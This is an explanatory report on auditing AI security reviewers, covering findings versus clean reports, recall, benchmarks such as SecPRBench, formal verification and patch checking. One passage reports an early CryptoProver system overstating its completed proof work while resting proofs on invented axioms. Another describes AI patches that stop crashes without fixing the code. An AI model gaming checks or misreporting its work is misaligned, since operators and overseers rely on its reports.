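# Auditing AI Systems That Perform Security Review

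## How AI security review works and what there is to audit

Security review is the search for flaws in software that would let an attacker steal data, take over a machine or stop it from working. Specialists have long done this by reading code, with the help of scanners, which match code against patterns of known mistakes, and fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of malformed input until it fails. Large language models now do part of this work. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) cites an early case from 2024, in which Google's AI agent Big Sleep started from a recent change to the database software SQLite and found a vulnerability before it reached a release.

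A language model on its own only produces text. To review code, it runs inside a harness, a program that gives it instructions and tools (for opening files or running tests, for example) and directs its work from step to step. An AI reviewer is a model in a harness that examines code or running systems for security flaws on behalf of defenders. The operator is the organisation whose code or systems are reviewed and which acts on the result, such as a bank, a browser maker or a water company. The operator receives either a list of findings, each a claim that a particular flaw exists, or a clean report, which means the review ended with no findings.

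Suppliers acknowledge that a tool's list of findings needs checking. OpenAI, for example, tells users that its Codex Security tool does not replace code-level validation, exploitability checks or human threat assessment. But operators often turn to such a tool because they have too few people to do that work, so they need another way to judge how far to rely on its findings.

### One flaw, from search to patch

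In March 2025 Mozilla disclosed CVE-2025-2857, a flaw in its Firefox browser. (CVE identifiers number the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a set of child processes with few rights, so that a malicious page that takes over its process still cannot reach the rest of the computer. When a child process needs something done that it lacks the rights to do, it sends a message to a privileged parent process. Because of the flaw, a hijacked child could make the parent return an unintentionally powerful handle, the token through which Windows lets a program use a resource, and the attacker could use that handle to escape the sandbox. Yang and colleagues point out that to catch this flaw, a reviewer must connect the messaging code to the way Windows treats handles and to the trust boundary between the two processes. A reviewer who knows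 only one of these has little reason to suspect the faulty code.

A current AI reviewer would begin with the whole project. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, Codex Security first analyses the code and writes a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The operator can edit this model. For Firefox, it should record that the parent process must not trust its child processes. The tool then searches for flaws and reports its findings. A useful finding explains what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition that violates. In the Firefox case, the trigger is a message from a hijacked child process, the unsafe operation is the return of the handle, and the violated condition is that a child never gains rights that the sandbox withholds. A finding that said only "Possible problem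 with handles" would point to the right code but leave the engineer to discover the flaw.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a finding is real, new and serious. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes how Codex Security triages a backlog of existing reports. It examines each claim, traces the relevant inputs and code paths, checks for controls that already block the attack, and then classifies the claim as warranting action, not applicable or needing further review. For the Firefox flaw, triage would have to establish that no other check removes the handle's privileges before the child receives it. People still do much of this work, and the volume has begun to strain them. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), paused its internet bug bounty programme in March 2026 because discoveries were outpacing the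 capacity of open-source maintainers to fix them, as The Hacker News reported in *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). Maintainers look after open-source projects and receive the reports about them, and some of those reports now give plausible descriptions of flaws that do not exist.

The best way to resolve doubt about a report is with a proof of concept, an input or program that shows the flaw exists by triggering it. In this case, it would be a program that acts as the hijacked child process, sends the message and receives a handle it shouldn't have access to. OpenAI's tool tries to validate findings in an isolated environment where it can, but this isn't always possible because some flaws depend on a particular machine, configuration or timing.

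The severity rating measures how much the flaw matters to this operator, which depends on what the attacker already has. The Firefox flaw helps only an attacker who has already taken over a child process through a different flaw, by giving them a way out of the sandbox. Two competent reviewers could agree on every line of the code and still rate the flaw differently because they assume different attackers.

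The finding then goes to the code's owner. If the operator wrote the code, that means its own engineers. Otherwise, the finder reports the flaw to the maintainer or vendor and keeps the details private until a fix exists. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published only cryptographic hashes for many flaws in April 2026. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that doesn't reveal the text itself, but once the text is published, anyone can check that Anthropic had written it earlier.

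The last stage is the patch. Codex Security can draft one and, when feasible, add a regression test that fails before the change and passes after it. If no reliable test is possible, the tool records the gap. An engineer decides whether to apply the patch. Even after that, the flaw may remain on machines that haven't been updated. OpenAI put more than 250 people on a security sprint across its own systems, and it cautions under the chart of completed fixes in *Defense Factory* that recording a fix as complete does not prove the repair was deployed and independently verified.

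CERT Polska, the Polish computer emergency team, went through the whole sequence with AI assistance, using OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the researchers directed the work, tested the findings on real systems and coordinated disclosure with MikroTik. After MikroTik released fixes, CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed. OpenAI is describing its own customer, but its account shows that people still carried out much of the sequence.

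### Three different jobs

"Security review" covers three jobs, and a good record in one is weak evidence about the others.

The narrowest form of AI security review examines a proposed code change. Developers submit changes to a shared project as pull requests, which colleagues read before merging them. The AI reviewer receives the diff (the lines added and removed) and the surrounding code, so it can start from the changed lines. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-hosting site, offers reviews at this stage. Yang and colleagues list its security reviews, added to the GitHub Copilot app on 14 July 2026, among current products.

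A search of an existing codebase has no such starting point. The flaw may be in any of millions of lines and may have been there for decades. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, on a line that automated tests had run five million times. It reported both flaws to the maintainers, who have patched them. Anthropic's product for this job, Claude Security, is in public beta for business customers. It scans a codebase deeply once, then keeps scanning as the code changes. Each finding comes with a severity rating and a suggested patch that a person must approve.

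The remaining job is penetration testing, which means attacking a live application, with permission, to learn what a real intruder could do. Some weaknesses show up only in a running system because they come from how the operator installed and connected the software, not from the code. OpenAI's Daybreak Red Team, in early access as of November 2026, uses several agents to read a web application's source code, investigate attack paths and confirm vulnerabilities, as Help Net Security describes in *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Unlike a tool that only reads a copy of the code, an agent that attacks a live service can bring it down or stray into a neighbouring system, so OpenAI also has to control which applications and endpoints its agents can reach.

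Product names in this market change, and the models behind them can change too. OpenAI launched its reviewer as Aardvark and renamed it Codex Security on 6 March 2026. By late November 2026, OpenAI was offering remote scanning and patching as Daybreak Defense Factory, while its command-line tool kept the Codex Security name. Claude Security was previously called Claude Code Security, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7 at the start of its public beta and now offers scans with Claude Mythos models. A test result from the spring may therefore describe a different system with the same name.

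### Who relies on the results

Public agencies as well as software companies now use these systems. OpenAI has given access to its cyber models to NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's ministry of digital transformation uses OpenAI's tools to help defend civilian infrastructure.

The largest step towards essential services came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected defenders access to its strongest security models. It began on 7 April 2026 with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They received Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about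 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, adding power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. In October the company began moving members into its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals several tiers of access.

Anthropic estimates that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it does not explain how it reached that figure. Even if the number were far smaller, the quality of an AI reviewer's work would still affect many people who have never heard of the reviewer and have no say in choosing it.

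### Who checks the checker

An AI reviewer examines infrastructure, the software and systems people depend on. An evaluator, who may be a customer, researcher, laboratory, firm or public body, tests the AI reviewer. A mistake by the AI reviewer leaves one operator with an unfixed flaw or a week of wasted triage, but a mistake by the evaluator can mislead every operator that relies on the evaluation.

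Evaluators make mistakes. Yang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested eight models on historical code changes. The models answered in free text, which can't be checked by running it as a program, so the researchers had a language model grade the answers. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the eight models being tested, and another of the eight, Claude Sonnet 5, had drafted most of the reference answers. The researchers recognized the problem, so they compared the judge's verdicts with those of a different model and checked a sample by hand. These steps were all sensible, but each could introduce errors of its own.

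If an AI reviewer needs an evaluator because nobody can take its output on trust, then the evaluator would seem to need one too, and so on. This is the regress problem. In practice, every chain of checks stops somewhere, often because money or patience runs out. An operator needs to know whether there can be a better reason to stop.

### What a test can be a test of

Part of the confusion about AI reviewers comes from evidence that answers a different question from the one the operator has.

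A capability test determines whether a model can do something at all, so one success is enough. The OpenBSD discovery is this kind of evidence. It shows that the model can find a subtle flaw that people had overlooked for 27 years, but not how many others the model missed.

A reliability test measures how often the deployed system gets the right answer. That rate can be low even when the model is capable of finding a flaw. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in one run out of ten. A tester who allows fifty independent runs will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 99.5%, and will then correctly report that the model can find the flaw. An operator who runs the scan once has a 90% chance of missing it.

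The object under test also differs. Operators use a model in a harness, with particular settings and a budget, rather than a bare model. When Yang and colleagues kept the model fixed and replaced a general-purpose harness with one built for security, the share of flaws found fell by about eight points with OpenAI's harness and rose by about eight with Anthropic's. They therefore present each result as describing the model and harness together.

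An audit of the developer's safety practices is a separate exercise, covering how the company tests its models before release, protects them from theft and keeps them from people who would misuse them. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. An auditor could investigate that statement thoroughly without learning how many flaws Claude Security misses in a hospital's code, and a developer with lax safeguards might still sell an excellent reviewer.

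An operator has three things to verify about an AI reviewer: its reliability, its access (what it can read, run and change, and who can see its results) and the incentives of those who build, sell and test it. Each needs its own check, because a reviewer can pass two and fail the third. A properly confined reviewer from a disinterested supplier may be bad at finding flaws. An accurate one may hold passwords it doesn't need, or leave descriptions of unpatched flaws where outsiders can read them. The supplier of an accurate, well-confined tool may still mislead its customers, for instance by publishing results only from the codebases where the tool did best.

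## Why a reported flaw can be tested and a clean report cannot

An evaluator assessing an AI reviewer's reliability has to treat reported flaws and clean reports differently, because one successful test can show that a reported flaw is real, but no test can show that a clean report is correct.

1. A finding is a claim that something exists: at least one input, in at least one state of the program, breaks a security condition.
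2. A single observed case proves a claim of that kind. If a proof of concept triggers the flaw, the flaw exists, however unreliable the AI reviewer that reported it.
3. A clean report, as operators use it, amounts to a claim that nothing of the kind exists: no input, in any state, breaks any security condition.
4. No finite set of tests proves such a claim, because the input that breaks the program may be one that nobody tried.

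An evaluator can therefore check findings one at a time but can judge clean reports only statistically, by measuring how often the AI reviewer misses known flaws.

More thorough testing doesn't solve this problem. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, made the general point that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure. It follows, he argued, that nobody can refute the claim that a given measure is necessary for security, because that would require showing that a system without it is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims improve through counterexamples,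 as scientific theories do, with defenders revising a claim after someone breaks it.

The asymmetry also limits how an evaluator can refute a false finding. Failing to write a proof of concept isn't enough, since a better attempt might succeed. Someone has to show that no input triggers the reported flaw. This is also a claim of absence, but it covers only one flaw, and an engineer can often settle it by locating the check that blocks the path.

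### Replay on three versions of the code

A crash alone is weak evidence. The program may have crashed on that input for years, or the tester may have built the program incorrectly. Proof-of-concept replay deals with this by running the same input on three versions of the code.

Suppose a developer's change removes a length check from an image decoder and a later repair restores it. The evaluator builds the decoder from before the change, after the change and after the repair, then feeds the same malformed image to each. The failure must occur only in the second build. Its absence from the first shows that the change made the failure possible, and its absence from the third shows that the failure depended on whatever the repair altered.

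Yang and colleagues used replay to validate the cases in their benchmark, SecPRBench. They required the failure to match the recorded root cause and gave no credit for unrelated crashes, failed builds or timeouts. For memory errors they relied on a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program and prints a diagnosis when the program accesses memory it shouldn't. Mechanical checks, mostly replay, settled 217 of the 265 cases, and people had to decide the other 48.

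Some of those 48 show where replay fails. In one Firefox case, a change let one part of the browser rewrite a piece of text while another part might be reading it. This is a race, meaning that the outcome depends on which part acts first. A test ran the relevant code and the sanitizer reported nothing. The adjudicators identified the missing synchronisation by comparing the source with the later fix. In FreeType, a font library, a debugger showed the program using an index outside its proper range, but the program had reserved more memory than it needed, so the sanitizer did not flag the access.

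Logic errors are harder to test because a program can have one while using memory correctly. For example, it might show one customer another customer's bank statement. Replay can still work, but only if someone first writes a check for what the program should have done. Some design flaws are harder still, because no particular input triggers them. A service that stores its customers' passwords unencrypted does so on every input, and nothing visibly fails until someone steals the database.

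Replay also depends on the quality of the patch. *PoCo* (2025), which describes an AI system that writes exploits for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), checks those exploits against developers' patches and identifies two ways the check can fail. If the patch is incomplete, a correct proof of concept still works on the patched code, and the evaluator wrongly rejects it. If a flaw needs two steps to trigger and the proof of concept reaches only the first, a patch that removes the first step will block it. The evaluator will then wrongly accept a proof of concept that never reached the flaw.

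### What a clean report is worth

An operator who receives a clean report still has to decide whether to ship the code. Suppose an AI reviewer examines 1,000 code changes, 50 of which contain a flaw. It finds 74% of the flaws, the recall that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5, and raises a false alarm on 20% of the sound changes. The number of flawed changes and the false-alarm rate are assumptions. For simplicity, the example also assumes that when the reviewer misses a flaw, it reports nothing else on that change.

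The reviewer then catches 37 flawed changes and passes 13. It raises false alarms on 190 of the 950 sound changes and passes 760. Of the 773 clean reports, 13 are wrong, or about 1.7%. Before the review, any given change had a 5% chance of being flawed.

In general, if *p* is the share of changes that are flawed, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound changes that draw a false alarm, then

chance of a flaw after a clean report = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

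The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | Flawed changes passed | Sound changes passed | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 760 | 1.7% |
| 1% of changes flawed | 2.6 | 792 | 0.3% |
| 20% of changes flawed | 52 | 640 | 7.5% |
| Recall 50% | 25 | 760 | 3.2% |
| Recall 90% | 5 | 760 | 0.7% |
| False alarms on 5% of sound changes | 13 | 902.5 | 1.4% |
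| False alarms on 50% | 13 | 475 | 2.7% |
| False alarms on 74% | 13 | 247 | 5.0% |

The share of flawed changes matters a great deal, and it is the input operators are least likely to know. SecPRBench can't provide it because every case in it was chosen for containing a flaw. In a project where a fifth of the changes are flawed, a change with a clean report is more likely to be flawed than an unreviewed change in the original example. False alarms have little effect on this risk until they become very common. Once the reviewer flags sound changes as often as flawed ones, at 74%, a clean report gives no information about whether a change is flawed.

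If each change with a clean report has a 1.7% chance of containing a flaw, and these risks are independent, a release of 100 such changes has about an 82% chance of containing at least one flaw.

The simplification about misses doesn't hold for Opus 5.5. It missed 69 of the 265 target flaws, but it returned an empty report for only six of them. For the other 63, it reported something other than the target flaw. It also filed findings on 85.3% of the repaired changes, and some of those findings may have been real flaws of another kind. An empty report from this model is therefore rare, and more reassuring than the example suggests. If repaired changes resembled ordinary sound ones, which is doubtful, an empty report would lower the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 0.8%.

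More often, engineers will receive a few findings, dismiss them and treat the change as clear. If they correctly dismiss every false finding but never find a flaw that the reviewer missed, they clear all 950 sound changes and the 13 flawed ones. The chance that a cleared change has a flaw is then about 1.3%.

An evaluator cannot avoid the formula by sampling clean reports directly, because confirming that a clean report is correct requires knowing that the code has no flaw, which is the original problem. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of clean reports hide a flaw, the evaluator would need to check about 300 of them, chosen at random, and confirm that every one is correct. Evaluators start from known flaws because they can at least be sure when the reviewer has missed one.

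### Proofs of absence and flaws without a trigger

Mathematical proof, as well as testing, can support a claim that code lacks a flaw. In formal verification, people or AI systems write a proof that code meets a specification, and a program checks the proof. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes such a campaign on the code that ships with the Rust programming language. The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but for each verified function it produced a proof that certain classes of dangerous behaviour cannot occur on any input within the proof's scope. No amount of testing could have established this. An evaluator can check an individual clean report if it comes with such a proof.

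Formal verification is an exception, and it may become more common. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, a system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for full functional verification in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99 in model fees. People traditionally did this work by hand, at great expense. CryptoProver still had to be given the contracts, which state what the code must do, and a library of facts to trust.

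The proof depends on those inputs being correct. A proof that a decoder never reads outside its buffer doesn't show whether the decoder should have accepted the file. Proofs also apply only to the code they cover. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, and one of these had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. *The Verification Facade* (2026), a later post from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, reports sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects, including wrong specifications and false proofs. Cryspen, which develops libcrux, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of the library is verified. It also lists what users of its older verified code must take on trust,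 including the verification framework and the compilers.

An AI system that writes proofs may also cheat. An early version of CryptoProver, which had its rules against cheating in the prompt, reported that it had completed 97.1% of the proof work on one library. An audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the system had invented, and that another five had broken neighbouring modules. The developers then moved the rules from the prompt into mechanical checks where they could. With a checked proof, the operator can trust the code only if the specification, the assumptions and the boundary are right, so someone still has to read those, though they are usually much shorter than the code. A whole browser or a bank's payment system may have no complete specification to prove anything against.

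Design flaws raise the opposite objection, that a finding can be correct even though no single input demonstrates it. Oscar Andersson, chief technology officer of the security vendor Oplane, describes a borderline case in Help Net Security's *Reachability makes AI threat modeling worth the trust*. A popular open-source project let users upload files of any type and served them back from its own web address. A security policy allowed browsers to run scripts only from that address. Every line of code did what its author intended, but together they let an attacker upload a script, have a victim's browser run it and take over the victim's account. The attack worked on a real build, so a proof of concept was possible, although it required a sequence of steps rather than a single malformed input.

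Andersson concedes that some architectural flaws take a lot of work to reproduce. For those he asks for a concrete attack path with named preconditions, so that a sceptic can dispute any step. For the unencrypted passwords, the path would begin with an attacker obtaining a copy of the database. Judging an argument about that path is slower than running a program and leaves more room for disagreement, but the evaluator can still examine the finding in isolation.

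He also suggests that an AI reviewer could make clean reports less opaque by listing the specific checks it ran and the exact line of the operator's code that passed or failed each one. An evaluator could then test every entry, and a false entry would expose a bad report. The evaluator couldn't test whether the list is complete, so the premise about absence still holds, but an operator would have much more information than an empty page provides.

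### Why a patch is a claim of absence

After an engineer patches a flaw, the natural check is to rerun the original proof of concept. If it no longer works, that shows only that the patch stops that one input. The operator needs to know that no input can still reach the flaw, which is a claim of absence.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) lists three usual automated checks for a patch: rerunning the proof of concept, rerunning the developers' tests, and fuzzing with variations on the original input. A patch can pass all three while the defect remains reachable by another route.

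Rerunning the original proof of concept is sometimes enough to expose a bad repair. Yang and colleagues include an attempted fix in SQLite that checked for 30 bytes where the code needed 46, and the same proof of concept worked before and after it. A flaw in the Linux file system XFS was subtler. The first patch added a bounds check but mixed up signed and unsigned numbers, so an attacker could get around it, as Help Net Security's *Multi-patch vulnerability fixes can leave open source exposed* (2026) explains. The complete fix arrived 18 days later. The XFS example comes from *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a University of Texas at Dallas study of 1,646 open-source CVEs that each had more than one patch. Incomplete fixes accounted for 641 of them. Many of the others had several patches for harmless reasons, such as a project copying the same repair to several supported versions.

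AI systems that write patches have the same problem, and a weak test can hide it. In *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 repair tasks in SEC-bench, an older test set, under the original rules. The paper warns that the model may have memorised the public fixes, and that a patch can suppress the crash without repairing the code. Northwestern University researchers tested for the second problem in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), using 112 historical bugs from 84 projects and the tests that the projects' developers had written for the real fixes. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), patches from the newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time. For one PHP bug, an AI-style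 patch threw an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

The gap between 90% and 61% includes at least one correct fix, which the benchmark failed because the agent had added its own test that clashed with the developers' test file. Even so, the crash test alone would have counted every faulty patch as a success.

A study by Oren Yomtov of Terra Security, a security vendor, suggests that incomplete fixes came to light much more often in 2026. His team searched all published CVE records and all GitHub-reviewed advisories for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or possible to bypass. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* reports his main result, that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported broken rose about eightfold in 2026. ITPro's *Hackers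 are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* reports that the share reported broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3%, with the jump coming after March. Yomtov says the CVE records show the same jump.

One of his examples is the webmail program Roundcube. In March 2026 its developers fixed a flaw that let attackers make the server contact private addresses. They blocked links to those addresses but overlooked other ways of writing them, and closing the gaps took fixes for three more CVEs between May and August.

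The eightfold rise is in *reported* failures, so it could mean that fixes got worse or that more people looked for holes in them. Terra doesn't attribute it directly to AI. Fixes for flaws that attackers have already exploited are reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors, and Yomtov thinks the likely reason is attention. Greater attention could also explain much of the eightfold rise, in which case many earlier fixes were probably just as incomplete and nobody noticed. Terra, as a vendor, also stands to gain if customers decide that patched software needs more testing. But its method can also miss broken fixes. In April Microsoft fixed a bypass of a Windows patch from February, and the new advisory doesn't mention the earlier CVE, so a search of advisories alone could miss the failed fix.

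An operator can have an AI reviewer check a patch like any other code change, but a clean report is less reassuring for a patch. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. If the formula uses 12% instead of 5%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, a patch with a clean report still has about a 4% chance of being defective. The true figure could well be higher, because catching an incomplete patch requires noticing what the developer left out. When the Texas researchers tested seven older detection models on code with incomplete fixes, every model was less than 50% accurate at telling vulnerable code from clean code. The models tended to give a function the same label before the fix, after the partial fix and after the complete fix.

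## Recall: what share of known flaws an AI reviewer finds

Recall is the share of a set of known flaws that an AI reviewer finds. The lower it is, the less assurance a clean report gives, so an operator has good reason to ask a supplier for the figure. Reported recall can vary widely even within one product line. When OpenAI announced Aardvark in October 2025, it said the tool had found 92% of "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities" in a set of test repositories, a figure that SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed to internal testing. A year later, Yang and colleagues measured 47.5% for Codex Security, as Aardvark is now called, on their SecPRBench benchmark.

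Both figures can be right, because the model, the settings, the task, the flaws and the rule for counting a flaw as found had all changed. An evaluator who picks easier flaws or a looser rule measures higher recall for the same AI reviewer.

### Where the known flaws come from

Evaluators can plant flaws themselves, take them from the public record, or use flaws that an organisation has confirmed in its own code.

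An evaluator who plants a flaw knows where it is and what it does, and can keep the code private so that no model has trained on it. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes such a test of MDASH, a system that coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents. Microsoft ran MDASH on an unpublished device driver that it uses to interview security researchers. MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in the driver, with no false positives.

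Planted flaws are limited by the ideas of whoever plants them. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the example of LAVA-M, a dataset of C programs with systematically injected memory errors. *GraftyVul* (2026) points out that many such methods put flaws into artificial or templated code, where real flaws don't arise. Its method takes flaws that the security company Nullify found in industry, recreates them in open-source projects, and confirms each one with an exploit that reads or changes a secret value placed in the program. *WitnessGym* (2026) also injects bugs into real projects, and in its blinded comparisons the injected changes were hard to tell from historical bugs. This answers the complaint about artificial code, but someone still chose which bugs to plant.

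AI systems now write some of the planted flaws. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) presents VulnBench 2.0, a test set from the security vendor Snyk. Some of its flaws come from demonstration applications that are vulnerable by design, and researchers added the rest with a coding assistant running OpenAI and Anthropic models. The researchers verified an exploit for every flaw but didn't record which model had seeded which application, so it is impossible to check whether a model does better on flaws that it or a closely related model wrote.

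Whoever plants the flaws also decides how hard they are to find. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes the Deception Benchmark, whose makers generated code samples, tried them on leading models and discarded any that a model got right easily. A low score on that benchmark is partly due to this selection, and a perfect score on a driver written for job interviews may likewise be partly due to how easy its flaws were to find.

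Flaws in the public record occurred in software people use, and outsiders can check every case. But the record includes only flaws that people have found and disclosed, as *CyberForge* (2026) notes, and a model may have seen the advisory and the fix in training. Some tests built from public flaws don't measure recall. MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real vulnerabilities. In the configuration Microsoft used, however, the system receives a description of each flaw and has to trigger it, whereas an AI reviewer at work gets no description.

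An organisation's own confirmed flaws are the closest match to those its AI reviewer will encounter, and they include mistakes in in-house frameworks that no public dataset covers. Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components and reports that it found 96% of the 28 flaws confirmed in one over five years, and all seven in the other. But Microsoft designed MDASH's agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, and it wrote a plugin to prove flaws in the first component. If that work drew on the test cases, the reported recall is too high. Outsiders can't check this because the code is private.

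### What counts as finding a flaw

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that nine in ten papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection had defined the task as judging whether a single function, seen in isolation, was vulnerable, although the answer almost always depends on how the rest of the program calls the function. The labels were often wrong as well. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a cleaner dataset called PrimeVul. One model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.26% on an older dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul.

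A yes-or-no question also rewards a model that answers yes to everything. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested models on pairs of functions, one from before a security fix and one from after it. On 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions, which would look like excellent recall, but it also flagged 84% of the repaired ones. It flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one in only 11% of pairs. A model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 25%, and is just as likely to get it reversed, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one. For 37 of the 68 models tested, the gap between right and reversed answers was too small to distinguish from zero.

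AWS found the same pattern in newer models that judged code in a single pass. With a direct prompt, each of the 12 models missed at most 5.2% of the vulnerable samples, but they flagged between 41.5% and 99% of the safe ones. Recall on yes-or-no judgments therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how often the model flags safe code.

Verdicts on whole code changes can mislead too. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own reviewer, PRGuard, and a commercial one, CodeRabbit, on 12 flawed changes from real projects. Each tool blocked ten. PRGuard identified the real flaw and supported it with evidence from the code in all ten of its blocks, while CodeRabbit did so in four. The test can't rank the tools fairly because PRGuard had originally found all 12 flaws, but a count of blocked changes would have scored them as equal. In one case, a reviewer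 blocked a change because of how the user interface displayed secrets but missed that users of one project could reach another project's data, so fixing the reported problem would have left the real flaw in place.

Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving credit only for the root cause. One of their cases comes from Wasmtime, which runs programs in a portable format called WebAssembly. These programs keep some of their data in numbered tables, and Wasmtime numbers the tables in two ways. One counts every table a program module can use, including those it imports, and the other counts only the tables the module defines. A change made the routine that fills a table expect the second kind of number. The change didn't include the code for Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers, which kept supplying the first kind. If the module has imported a table, the same number can refer to two different tables,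 so the routine can act on the wrong one.

The reviewer gets credit for explaining this mismatch, even without a working attack, but not for warning about table bounds on the same call. Adding a bounds check would still leave the wrong table.

Measured recall depends heavily on how strict the scoring rule is. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% of the SecPRBench flaws under root-cause credit. If any finding in the right file counted, its recall would be about 96%. But across the eight models, that looser rule would also count about 75% of the reports on repaired code as detections, even though the flaw is gone.

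### SecPRBench

Yang and colleagues started from more than 7,000 raw records, narrowed them to 768 candidates and ended with 265 flaws in nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust. The projects include Firefox, the encryption library OpenSSL, and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. They fixed the flaws between January 2025 and June 2026.

The researchers traced each flaw to the change that introduced it and paired that change with a repaired version. Earlier benchmarks mostly created flawed changes by undoing all or part of a later fix, which concentrates the change on the lines that needed repair. The median historical change in SecPRBench, by contrast, touches four files and 173 lines, and many of those lines are unrelated to the flaw. The model can read the change, its commit message and the full code, but not the project's history or the web. Each model reviewed each change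 once.

| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Recall | Recall on memory errors | Recall on logic errors | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.83 |
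| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | $3.33 |

The top four models do not differ significantly from one another, but each is clearly ahead of each of the other four. The gap comes from the harder flaws. Every model except MiniMax M3 found at least 90% of the flaws that at least six of the other seven models found. Of the flaws that only one to three others found, the top four found 48% to 57% and the rest found 5% to 19%. There were 23 flaws that no model found.

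Every model did worse on logic errors than on memory errors. About a third of the logic errors are in V8, which was also the hardest project, but the gap remains when V8 is excluded. Recall also fell as the explanation of a flaw involved more files, from about 70% for one file to under 40% for five or more.

In 68% of misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong diagnosis. One example is CVE-2026-3805 in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A nine-line change left a request with a pointer to text that belonged to the connection. After curl closed the connection and released its memory, the pointer led to memory that the program might already be using for something else. This error is called a use-after-free.

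All eight models reported something in the right file. Four said that curl leaked the memory by never releasing it, and the three GPT models called the line a logic bug. The fix for a leak is to release the memory, but curl had released it too early, so an engineer who trusted that diagnosis could easily have made the wrong repair. Strict scoring somewhat understates the reports' value to a careful reader, because an engineer who used them only to locate suspicious code might still have found the flaw.

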